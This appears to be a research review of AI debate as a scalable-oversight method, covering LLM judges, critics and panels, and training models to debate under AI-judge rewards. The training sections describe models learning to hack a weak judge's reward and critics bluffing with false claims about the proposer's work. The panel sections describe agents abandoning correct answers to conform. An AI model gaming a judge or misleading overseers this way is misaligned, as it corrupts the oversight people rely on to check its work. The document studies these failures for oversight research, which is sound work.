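Discussion did not make up for this. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that when models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

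Human ratings, however, are an unreliable guide to the truth. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) examines 36,464 submissions to a 2027 conference and finds a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which a second committee reached a different decision on 23% of papers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, conclude that AI reviews are now better than those of well-paid human experts. A weakness that the models "missed" may have been a human reviewer's mistake, and the main count of omissions leaves out problems that only the models noticed.

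Newsroom America reports that nine AI decision-makers unanimously contradicted the conference's verdict on 11.2% of papers after reading AI reviews, but on only 5.8% after reading the human ones. The conference had based its verdicts on those same human reviews, which could also explain the gap, since they should predict the verdicts better even if the AI reviews were just as accurate.

The convergence is harder to dismiss, because the models' ratings moved towards each other but not towards the human average. If discussion had moved the models towards the truth, their ratings should have moved at least slightly towards that average, unless it contains almost no information about a paper's quality. Human panels can behave similarly. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) describes an experiment with grant reviewers in which discussion increased agreement within panels and reduced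 it between them.

### Conformity, persuasion or shared training

Shared training is the easiest of the three explanations to test, because its effects appear in the agents' first answers, before they read each other's. It can explain why debates fail to correct some errors, and it may explain why an agent with the right answer starts in the minority. Another cause is needed to explain why that agent then switches to a wrong answer.

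Some agents would have changed their answers even without peers. But in *The Cost of Consensus*, Qwen scored higher when given unrelated solutions than when given its peers' solutions. This suggests that, for that model at least, something in the peers' messages did harm that a longer prompt and a second attempt alone did not.

It is much harder to tell whether agents gave in to the number of peers who disagreed or to their arguments. Wynn and colleagues found that agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else in the group had given it. This looks like conformity, but an isolated agent also reads more arguments against its answer. If nobody else got the question right, it was probably hard, so the agent may also have been unsure from the start.

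*The Cost of Consensus* reports that agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and that the rate was already high when they saw only two peers. The rate alone doesn't show whether the agents were wrong to conform, since following the majority is sensible when the majority is usually right. The same ambiguity arises when a judge in the minority gives way to a panel, or when agents reviewing software all endorse the same false alarm.

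Wynn and colleagues tried to reduce conformity by telling agents that they would score a point for each correct answer and nothing for agreement. The agents abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. This is slight evidence against simple sycophancy, but agents would also behave this way if bad arguments persuaded them or if they ignored the instruction.

Some separate evidence suggests that presentation can sway models. The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. Those reviewers were scoring a single document rather than an exchange between agents.

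In both Wynn and colleagues' debates and those in *The Cost of Consensus*, agents received their peers' answers and reasoning together, so neither experiment can separate conformity from persuasion. A direct test would show agents the same wrong answer from the same number of peers and vary only whether it came with a convincing argument, a poor one or none. The distinction matters for debate design because hiding peers' final answers might protect an agent from conformity but would leave it just as exposed to a persuasive wrong argument.

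## Experiments in which a judge decides

An agent arguing before a judge doesn't have to agree with its opponent, so other agents can't talk it out of a right answer. But the result then depends on whether the judge can tell a good argument from a bad one. In early experiments, debate helped judges a lot when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and much less when the judge could see everything the debaters could.

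### Hidden texts and visible problems

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about science fiction stories. The judges saw each question and two possible answers, but not the story. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, both with access to the story, argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a program marked for the judge which quotes were genuine.

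| | AI judge | Human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap between a judge with no information about the story and one with the full text. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy. Human judges who chose wrongly after a debate most often did so because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotes.

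Much of the benefit probably came from the quotes. Khan and colleagues warn that without them a dishonest debater could invent a different plot, and the judge would have no way to find out.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. In three of the tasks, the judge could not see an article that the debater could. On these, debate beat both consultancy and the judge's unaided answer for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all the judges did better still when they read the article themselves.

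In the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy, but its advantage over the judge answering alone mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself.

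The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, defended the answer it would have chosen anyway. Judges were much more likely to notice that this answer was wrong if an opponent argued against it, but having an opponent also made them somewhat less likely to accept the answer when it was right.

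Technical problems usually resemble the tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge, because someone reviewing a proof or a program can normally see all of it but lacks the skill or time to check it. But a critic may have read a codebase too large for the judge to read, or run a program that the judge can't run. In those cases, a test log could serve the same purpose as the verified quotes in the story experiment.

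### A critic for code and logic

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic can help when the judge sees the whole problem. The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, and hidden tests checked each solution. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems on their own. The judges solved 52% to 65% of the code problems, but only 12.5% and 28.8% of the puzzles.

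The proposer gave a solution, and the critic wrote an opening statement for or against it. Both then wrote two rounds of speeches, and the judge decided whether the solution was right. For comparison, some judges saw only the solution, some also read the proposer's defence of it (consultancy), and some saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement.

The scores are macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for right solutions and an F1 score for wrong ones. For right solutions, precision P is the share of accepted solutions that are right, and recall R is the share of right solutions that the judge accepts. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either P or R is low. The F1 score for wrong solutions uses the same formula, with rejections in place of acceptances.

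The judge in the earlier example, which accepts 63 of 70 right solutions and 6 of 30 wrong ones, has an F1 of 0.91 for right solutions and 0.79 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.85, or 85 points. A judge that accepted all 100 solutions would score only 41 points, because its F1 for wrong solutions would be zero.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
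| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points with the first three pairings. It made no clear difference with the other two, where the data rule out gains of more than about 4 points. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing depended partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and debate's lead fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

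Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the larger Qwen pairing's gain. Giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one raised its score by only 2.1 points, which could be due to chance. The smaller Qwen judge scored 5.6 points lower with two consultants than with one.

### Which mistakes the critic prevents

The next table shows the judges' mistakes on the three pairings that gained. The first number in each cell is the percentage of all solutions that were wrong but accepted, and the second is the percentage that were right but rejected.

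| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 9.2 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 19.2 / 0.8 | 18.5 / 0.8 |

Compared with consultancy, debate reduced false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and didn't increase false rejections. These figures are shares of all solutions, so the reduction among wrong solutions was larger. About 26% of the larger Qwen debater's programs were wrong. Its judge accepted roughly 61% of those after consultancy and still accepted 33% after debate.

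Some of the improvement came from avoiding the harm done by consultancy, in which the judge hears only the proposer's defence. Consultancy made the Gemini and Claude judges accept more wrong solutions than they did with no defence. With a critic, the Claude judge accepted slightly more wrong solutions than when it saw only the solution, but it improved overall because it rejected fewer correct ones.

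One programming task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. The proposer's program had a mistake in its check for impossible requests. With three nodes, the smallest possible sum is 5, but the program would accept a requested sum of 3. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, added one trivial case and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked through a three-node case of its own and rejected the program.

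### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the solution, and the judge must check what the critic says.

Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two that didn't help their judges. Whether a debater helped depended on how it compared with the judge. In the smaller Qwen pairing, the debater was only 0.7 points better than the judge, and in the gpt-oss pairing it was slightly worse, so neither judge had much to gain from the debate.

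To see whether the judges checked the critics' claims, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the transcripts. In the three pairings that gained, the judges did some checking in 91% to 100% of their correct verdicts after a critique or a debate. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The smaller Qwen judge also checked less with a critic. No human confirmed Opus's labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be sampling error.

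In one case, the gpt-oss judge approved an incorrect short program with 99% confidence. The program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1, so running it on that input would have revealed the error. The critic named that input but got the program's output wrong. The judge replied with a table listing a special rule for 0 that the program didn't contain.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the five pairings can't show which condition matters more. A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the gap in ability matters. Elasky and colleagues kept the larger Qwen debater's transcripts but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model. The new judge scored 80.1 points from the solution alone, compared with 66.1 for the old one, but after debate the two judges scored almost the same, 83.7 and 83.3. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points.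 When they also used the simpler prompt, the lead was 1.9 points, which could be chance.

The evidence about checking is less convincing. In the pairings that gained, judges who saw a critic scored within 3 points of the critic itself, so anyone who trusted the critic could have used its verdict without the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest in a post about the same research, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that the judges were probably often rubber-stamping the critic's view. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because critics tend to be wrong about the harder problems. But this judge appeared to check nearly all the time, so a check in a transcript isn't evidence that the judge checked well.

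Telling a judge to be sceptical can also make its verdicts worse. The original prompt told the judge to test the program independently and look for an input that would break it. In one case, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge invented a bug involving a line that could never run in the situation the judge described. The simpler prompt, which dropped these instructions, helped the Qwen judge when there was no critic but made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because gpt-oss then wrote more verdicts in the wrong format.

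### What rebuttals add

Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings that improved, the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate on 94% to 99% of solutions. For the larger Qwen pairing, a full debate used about 60,000 tokens per problem and a single critique about 31,000. With the Claude models, a full debate cost $1.55 per puzzle and a single critique $0.76.

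Earlier experiments had similar results. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one, and letting human judges ask questions didn't help in the story experiment. On this evidence, a system that needs only a verdict can usually leave out the rebuttals.

These experiments don't refute the theory in which each exchange halves the part of an argument in dispute, because they didn't require debaters to narrow their disagreement. The debaters wrote general speeches at the same time, and could repeat a mistake instead of answering an objection. In one case, a critic traced a correct program but left out a line that reduced a counter. The proposer pointed this out, but the critic repeated the faulty trace. Rebuttals might be more useful if the critic had to name one line or input and the proposer had to respond to it.

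### Mathematics and a disputed score

The post added three sets of competition mathematics problems in June 2026. Its results make the choice of baseline look even more important.

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
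| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate scored higher than consultancy in every row, but only the larger Qwen judge did better with debate than with the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge did about equally well either way, and the smaller Qwen judge scored 5 points lower with debate. Beating consultancy is weak evidence that debate is worth using, because in mathematics all three judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution.

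These scores also measure only whether the judge recognises a correct final answer. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiments for this reason. In one pilot debate, the proposer assumed without proof that a particular sequence gave the largest possible ratio, and the critic accepted the assumption. The final number was right, so a judge that approved the solution would have received full credit despite missing the gap in the argument.

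A commenter on the post objected to macro-F1 because it gives higher scores to judges that divide their verdicts evenly. If half the solutions are right, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 50 points, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 40. Since consultancy makes judges more agreeable, the metric could exaggerate debate's advantage. Elasky and colleagues replied that for the larger Qwen pairing on code, the effect would account for only about 1 of the 14 points.

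Debate also beat consultancy on accuracy, but the gains were smaller than in macro-F1. Debate was about 11 percentage points more accurate for both logic pairings and 7.6 points more accurate for the larger Qwen pairing on code. In mathematics, debate with that same Qwen pairing led by 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 2.5 points in accuracy.

The commenter also said that the procedure was closer to a grader with extra steps than to adversarial debate. That seems right, since the critic was free to agree and had no reason to prefer winning to being correct. The results are good evidence for adding an independent critique, but weak evidence on whether competition helps reveal the truth.

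### Human judges and factual claims

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on claims about science and technology, dividing them among five procedures. One item concerned whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported early research. Each person chose between two statements, read or took part in an exchange, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement in three short turns.

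Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. It didn't clearly change in the consultancy group, where it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. A third group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that what they learned carried over to the new question.

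The main result is encouraging but less impressive than the 16-point gain makes it seem. Guessing would score 50%, and the debate group started well below that, so its score was likely to rise somewhat even if the arguments did little. The debate and consultancy groups finished about 9 points apart, which could be due to chance with roughly a hundred people in each group.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Human accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. This comparison is more convincing because both groups started at nearly the same accuracy. AI judges given human-like personas reached 78.5%, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without them.

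Results for AI judges were more mixed in Carro and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debate and could become confused about much of what they knew.

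None of these claims required a judge to follow a calculation or find a bug. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. The human results therefore support debate as a way to inform people about unfamiliar facts, but they are only indirect evidence about how well it works for proofs and programs.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also combined several people's verdicts. The accuracy of a majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and that of a vote weighted by each person's confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These were the largest gains in the study, but they don't show that voting itself helped much, because the individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate.

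Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer didn't help either. Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When people discussed it with two AI models instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points, which could easily be chance.

In the AI panels, Carro and colleagues told some judges to start with a true belief about the topic and others to start with a false one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven were not reliably better than panels of three.

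Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but lowered the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of one model from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges that were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges that were wrong switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%.

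The improvement with varied judges fits the earlier evidence that copies of one model make the same mistakes and pull each other towards the majority. But the varied judges also had different personas, so the improvement may not have come from the models alone. The artificial beliefs are also a problem, because a model told both to believe something false and to change its mind if the evidence is good enough may be choosing which instruction to follow.

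On the whole, these results favour collecting separate verdicts over requiring a consensus. When judges must agree, a mistaken judge has more opportunity to persuade the others.

### Competing and cooperating to find errors

The debaters' instructions can also change what a judge learns. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* compares three formats on a task closer to ordinary review, in which models decide whether an answer by GPT-4 contains a mistake. GPT-4 had been asked to write mathematics problems that met a set of requirements, check claims against evidence, and decide whether questions were answerable.

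In the competitive format, one debater argues that the answer is sound and the other that it is faulty. In the consensus-seeking format, the agents revise their views towards agreement. In the collaborative format, each agent adds evidence the other has missed, concedes correct points and looks for weaknesses in its own claims, and then a judge decides. The table shows average F2 scores over ten runs. F2 resembles F1 but gives recall more weight, so missed errors lower the score more than false alarms do.

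| Debaters (the first also judges) | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

The competitive format did badly because the judge missed many more errors. A debater told to defend a faulty answer would misstate the task's requirements or sound more certain than it should, and the judge often believed it. More rounds made this worse. Changing the judge moved the competitive format's average score by almost 23 points and the collaborative format's by 0.03, so the collaborative transcripts seem to have been much easier to judge.

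The collaborative format's lead over a single good model was much smaller. It scored 2 to 3 points higher in three of four comparisons and 1.6 points lower in the fourth, where GPT-4o-mini was paired with a much weaker model. At similar cost, it also beat repeated attempts by one model and a vote between the two models.

These results are hard to interpret because F2 penalizes false alarms only lightly. If 60% of the answers were faulty, a judge that flagged every answer would score 88 points. A high score therefore doesn't show that a system could tell good answers from bad, and the same models would look worse in a job where false alarms do more harm.

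The competitive and collaborative formats also differed in more than their incentives. The collaborative format included checks on quotations and skipped the debate when the agents already agreed. Skipping those debates improved the competitive format too, though it still did worse than the collaborative one. The experiment gives good reason not to make a critic defend a position it thinks is wrong, but it doesn't show that competition itself caused the failure.

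### What makes a judge useful

A judge doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, yet it scored 90.6 points when judging debates about them. The gpt-oss judge solved 59% of its programming problems but gained almost nothing from a critic. A critic seems to help most when it can give the judge something the judge would have missed but can check, such as an input that breaks a program or a grid that contradicts the proposed rule.

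AI judges of intermediate ability probably benefit most from debate. Gemma 7B and Gemma 3 4B did worse after reading arguments, perhaps because they couldn't evaluate them. A judge as capable as the debaters has less to learn from them and can still be misled. Comparing models on general benchmarks can't identify this intermediate range, because the benefit depends on how well the judge and critic assess the particular kind of work under review.

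A judge that merely follows a good critic looks accurate but adds nothing to the critic's verdict. The break-even rule for debates also applies to a judge. If a critic is right about 90 of 100 solutions and the judge wrongly overrules it on 5% of those 90, the judge must catch at least 45% of the critic's 10 mistakes to break even.

Anyone planning to use such a system could measure this directly by giving the judge solutions known to be correct or incorrect, along with both sound and false critiques. The false critiques matter most because a critic trained to win the judge's approval may learn to make them as convincing as sound ones.

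## Experiments that train models to debate

Training models to debate is a harder test of debate than asking existing models to argue. An existing critic misleads the judge only when it happens to make a convincing mistake. In training, the critic is rewarded for winning, whether or not it is right, so over thousands of debates it tends to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and the proposer can do the same.

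These experiments use reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a problem, a scoring system gives each one a number called a reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. In mathematics, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with an answer key. Most work has no answer key, so developers can use an AI judge's verdict as the reward. If the judge tends to accept answers written in a confident style, the model will learn to write that way whether or not its answers are right, and its reward will rise while its accuracy falls. Researchers hope a critic can prevent this kind of judge hacking.

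An early paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, describes training models to debate questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers reported that judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. In 2026, several groups tried training on mathematics and code that the judge could see in full.

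### Competition mathematics with a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of about the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. (Kenton also led the 2024 experiment with untrained debaters on nine tasks.) The researchers used problems resembling those in the AIME competition and kept half of them out of training to measure accuracy on new problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

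One model played both the proposer and the critic, with different instructions for each role. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic wrote a short critique, and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. Both players could reason privately before writing. The judge voted eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic's was the remaining share, so if six votes went to the proposer, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

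For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the same model with the judge but no critic, and with an answer key in place of the judge. Training with the answer key shows roughly how much the model could learn from a perfect reward.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

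Replacing the judge with the answer key raised peak accuracy by 4.67 points, and adding a critic raised it by 2.11 points. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that debate recovered 45% of the gap (2.11/4.67).

That percentage makes a two-point gain sound large. It is also uncertain, because the answer-key figure comes from one run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that run had peaked a point higher, and 57% if it had peaked a point lower. Kenton and colleagues also report a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds. The four debate runs used three different word limits for the critic and one alternative set of instructions, and their results were similar.

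### What happened after the peak

Without a critic, accuracy peaked early in training and then fell while the reward kept rising, whereas with a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. This stability matters more than the two-point difference because anyone training a model without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks.

The judge's own performance followed the same pattern. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares verdicts with the truth. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects. Then

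MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of about 0. A judge that accepts 63 of 70 right answers and 6 of 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.69. Suppose the proposer then learns to persuade this judge, and the judge now accepts 69 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. The proposer's average reward rises because the judge accepts 93% of its answers instead of 69%, but the judge's MCC falls to 0.33.

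In the runs without a critic, MCC fell steadily. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions showed one habit that won approval without improving the mathematics. With a critic, MCC held up for much longer, and the proposer's later solutions didn't show the same habits, although they still skipped steps.

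An experiment that used only a fifth of the training problems suggests why models learn judge hacking so easily. The smaller set badly hurt training with the answer key, because the model improved much more on the problems it had practised than on new ones. It hurt training against the judge less. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a weakness in the judge may be much the same on every problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. If so, even a few problems that reward judge hacking could affect a model's behaviour across many problems.

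Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycles that Irving and colleagues worried about, in which debaters forget how to expose lies and then have to relearn it. They paired each version of the proposer with slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. The proposer improved for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%, and their results were fairly stable after that. The researchers saw no clear cycles, though comparing neighbouring versions might miss a slow cycle.

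Two simpler remedies, making solutions easier to compare and making them easier to read, did not achieve what debate did. Judge hacking set in faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### The critic's word limit

These results depended on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic's messages grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long critiques. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs. Kenton and colleagues now think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

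The 150-word limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. A missing case in a long proof might take a paragraph just to describe. The judge also saw only the critic's final message, so the limit could keep the judge from seeing a sound objection that the critic had worked out in private.

Even with the limit, the critics were not especially honest. They often found steps that the proposer had skipped, but they also raised trivial objections and overstated them. They frequently conceded that a solution was right early in training, but rarely did by the end. The default instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, while an alternative version told it to make the strongest case against every solution. Critics trained with either version ended up behaving the same way, because a critic that agrees with the proposer usually gets no reward.

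Kenton and colleagues also told some proposers to give wrong answers. Training overrode these instructions too, and accuracy eventually peaked at about the usual level. This is a mild test of whether debate can correct a dishonest model, since an instruction is much easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are less concerned about dishonest critics because they plan to discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. They want the critic only to put pressure on the proposer, and they compare it to a defence attorney who argues a case regardless of guilt. Under this plan, debate prevents errors during training but doesn't correct any in use. A critic that reviews finished code or proofs would itself need to be reliable, and this experiment gives little reason to expect that.

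A follow-up experiment helps explain why honest persuasion is hard to learn. Kenton and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and used the answer key to reward the critic for telling right solutions from wrong ones, which it learned to do reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could evidently tell many right answers from wrong ones but had trouble convincing the judge, which may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too slow to change its verdict.

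The judge's task may have made this worse. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still end in a right answer. Even if the critic exposed a bad step, the judge might still have had to solve the rest of the problem to reach a verdict. In the theory of debate before a judge, however, finding one bad step settles the dispute.

### A weaker judge and an extra turn

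Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, which left it little chance of solving the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed this, and letting the proposer answer the critic slowed it further. With that extra turn, the proposer became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a single critique.

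Rebuttals added almost nothing in the experiments with untrained debaters, and nothing here when the judge was at full strength. They may therefore be useful mainly when the judge can't check a critique for itself. Against the weakened judge, the critic relied heavily on bluffing, including false claims about what the proposer had written. A proposer that was allowed to reply could point this out, although its replies also became more aggressive over time.

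### More accurate proposals from a less accurate judge

Wells and colleagues (2026), in a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, had less success in protecting the judge. They trained debaters based on Qwen3 30B on the harder problems in MATH, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge and one random seed per method. Training with debate produced more accurate proposals than training with a judge alone. But the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When Qwen3 30B was also the judge, all the methods improved accuracy by similar amounts, and the judge again became too ready to reject solutions, but more slowly.

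A worsening judge can still train a better proposer, because training depends on which attempts receive more reward than others. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training favors correct solutions. This stops working if the judge rejects practically everything, because the rewards then no longer differ.

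Both experiments therefore show that debate can improve the proposer, but their results conflict on whether it protects the judge. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems. Qwen3 30B could already solve most of the problems it was given, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their explanation is also plausible because an honest critic can earn almost no reward when nearly every solution is right, so the critic can increase its reward only by learning to attack correct work. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of the answers were still wrong at the peak, which left more errors for an honest critic to find.

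But the critic's word limit may matter just as much. A 768-token message has room for several hundred words, while Kenton and colleagues allowed at most 150. Their critics dominated the game when they had no limit. The speaking order could also contribute. In the longer of Wells and colleagues' two debate formats, the critic spoke last, and it sometimes agreed with the proposer at first and then condemned the solution when the proposer could no longer reply. In Kenton and colleagues' longer format, the proposer spoke last. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time.

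### Choosing the best of many arguments

Training runs are expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute called best-of-N selection. A model writes many responses, and the experimenters pick the ones the judge favours most. This imitates the pressure of training without changing the model.

The experiment used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6 35B, then judged each exchange with a single "yes" or "no", and the probability it assigned to "yes" became the proposer's score.

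To select among N solutions, suppose the experimenters draw n of them at random, allowing repeats, and keep the one with the highest score. The solution ranked r from the bottom is the one they keep with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With N = 50 and n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% if the experimenters drew only once. For the critic, selection instead favours critiques that lower the proposer's score. The experimenters score each solution by its average after this selection, then select among the solutions.

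On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, but adding a critic reversed this. A critic also improved accuracy on the Lean proofs, where it made the judge less likely to approve wrong ones. On the grid puzzles, selecting by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

Selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy in any of the three areas. However, the sample was small and the estimates became noisier as selection got stricter, so the experiment could have missed a benefit. Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming problems, usually because they found an input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input, and choosing more persuasive critiques lowered accuracy.

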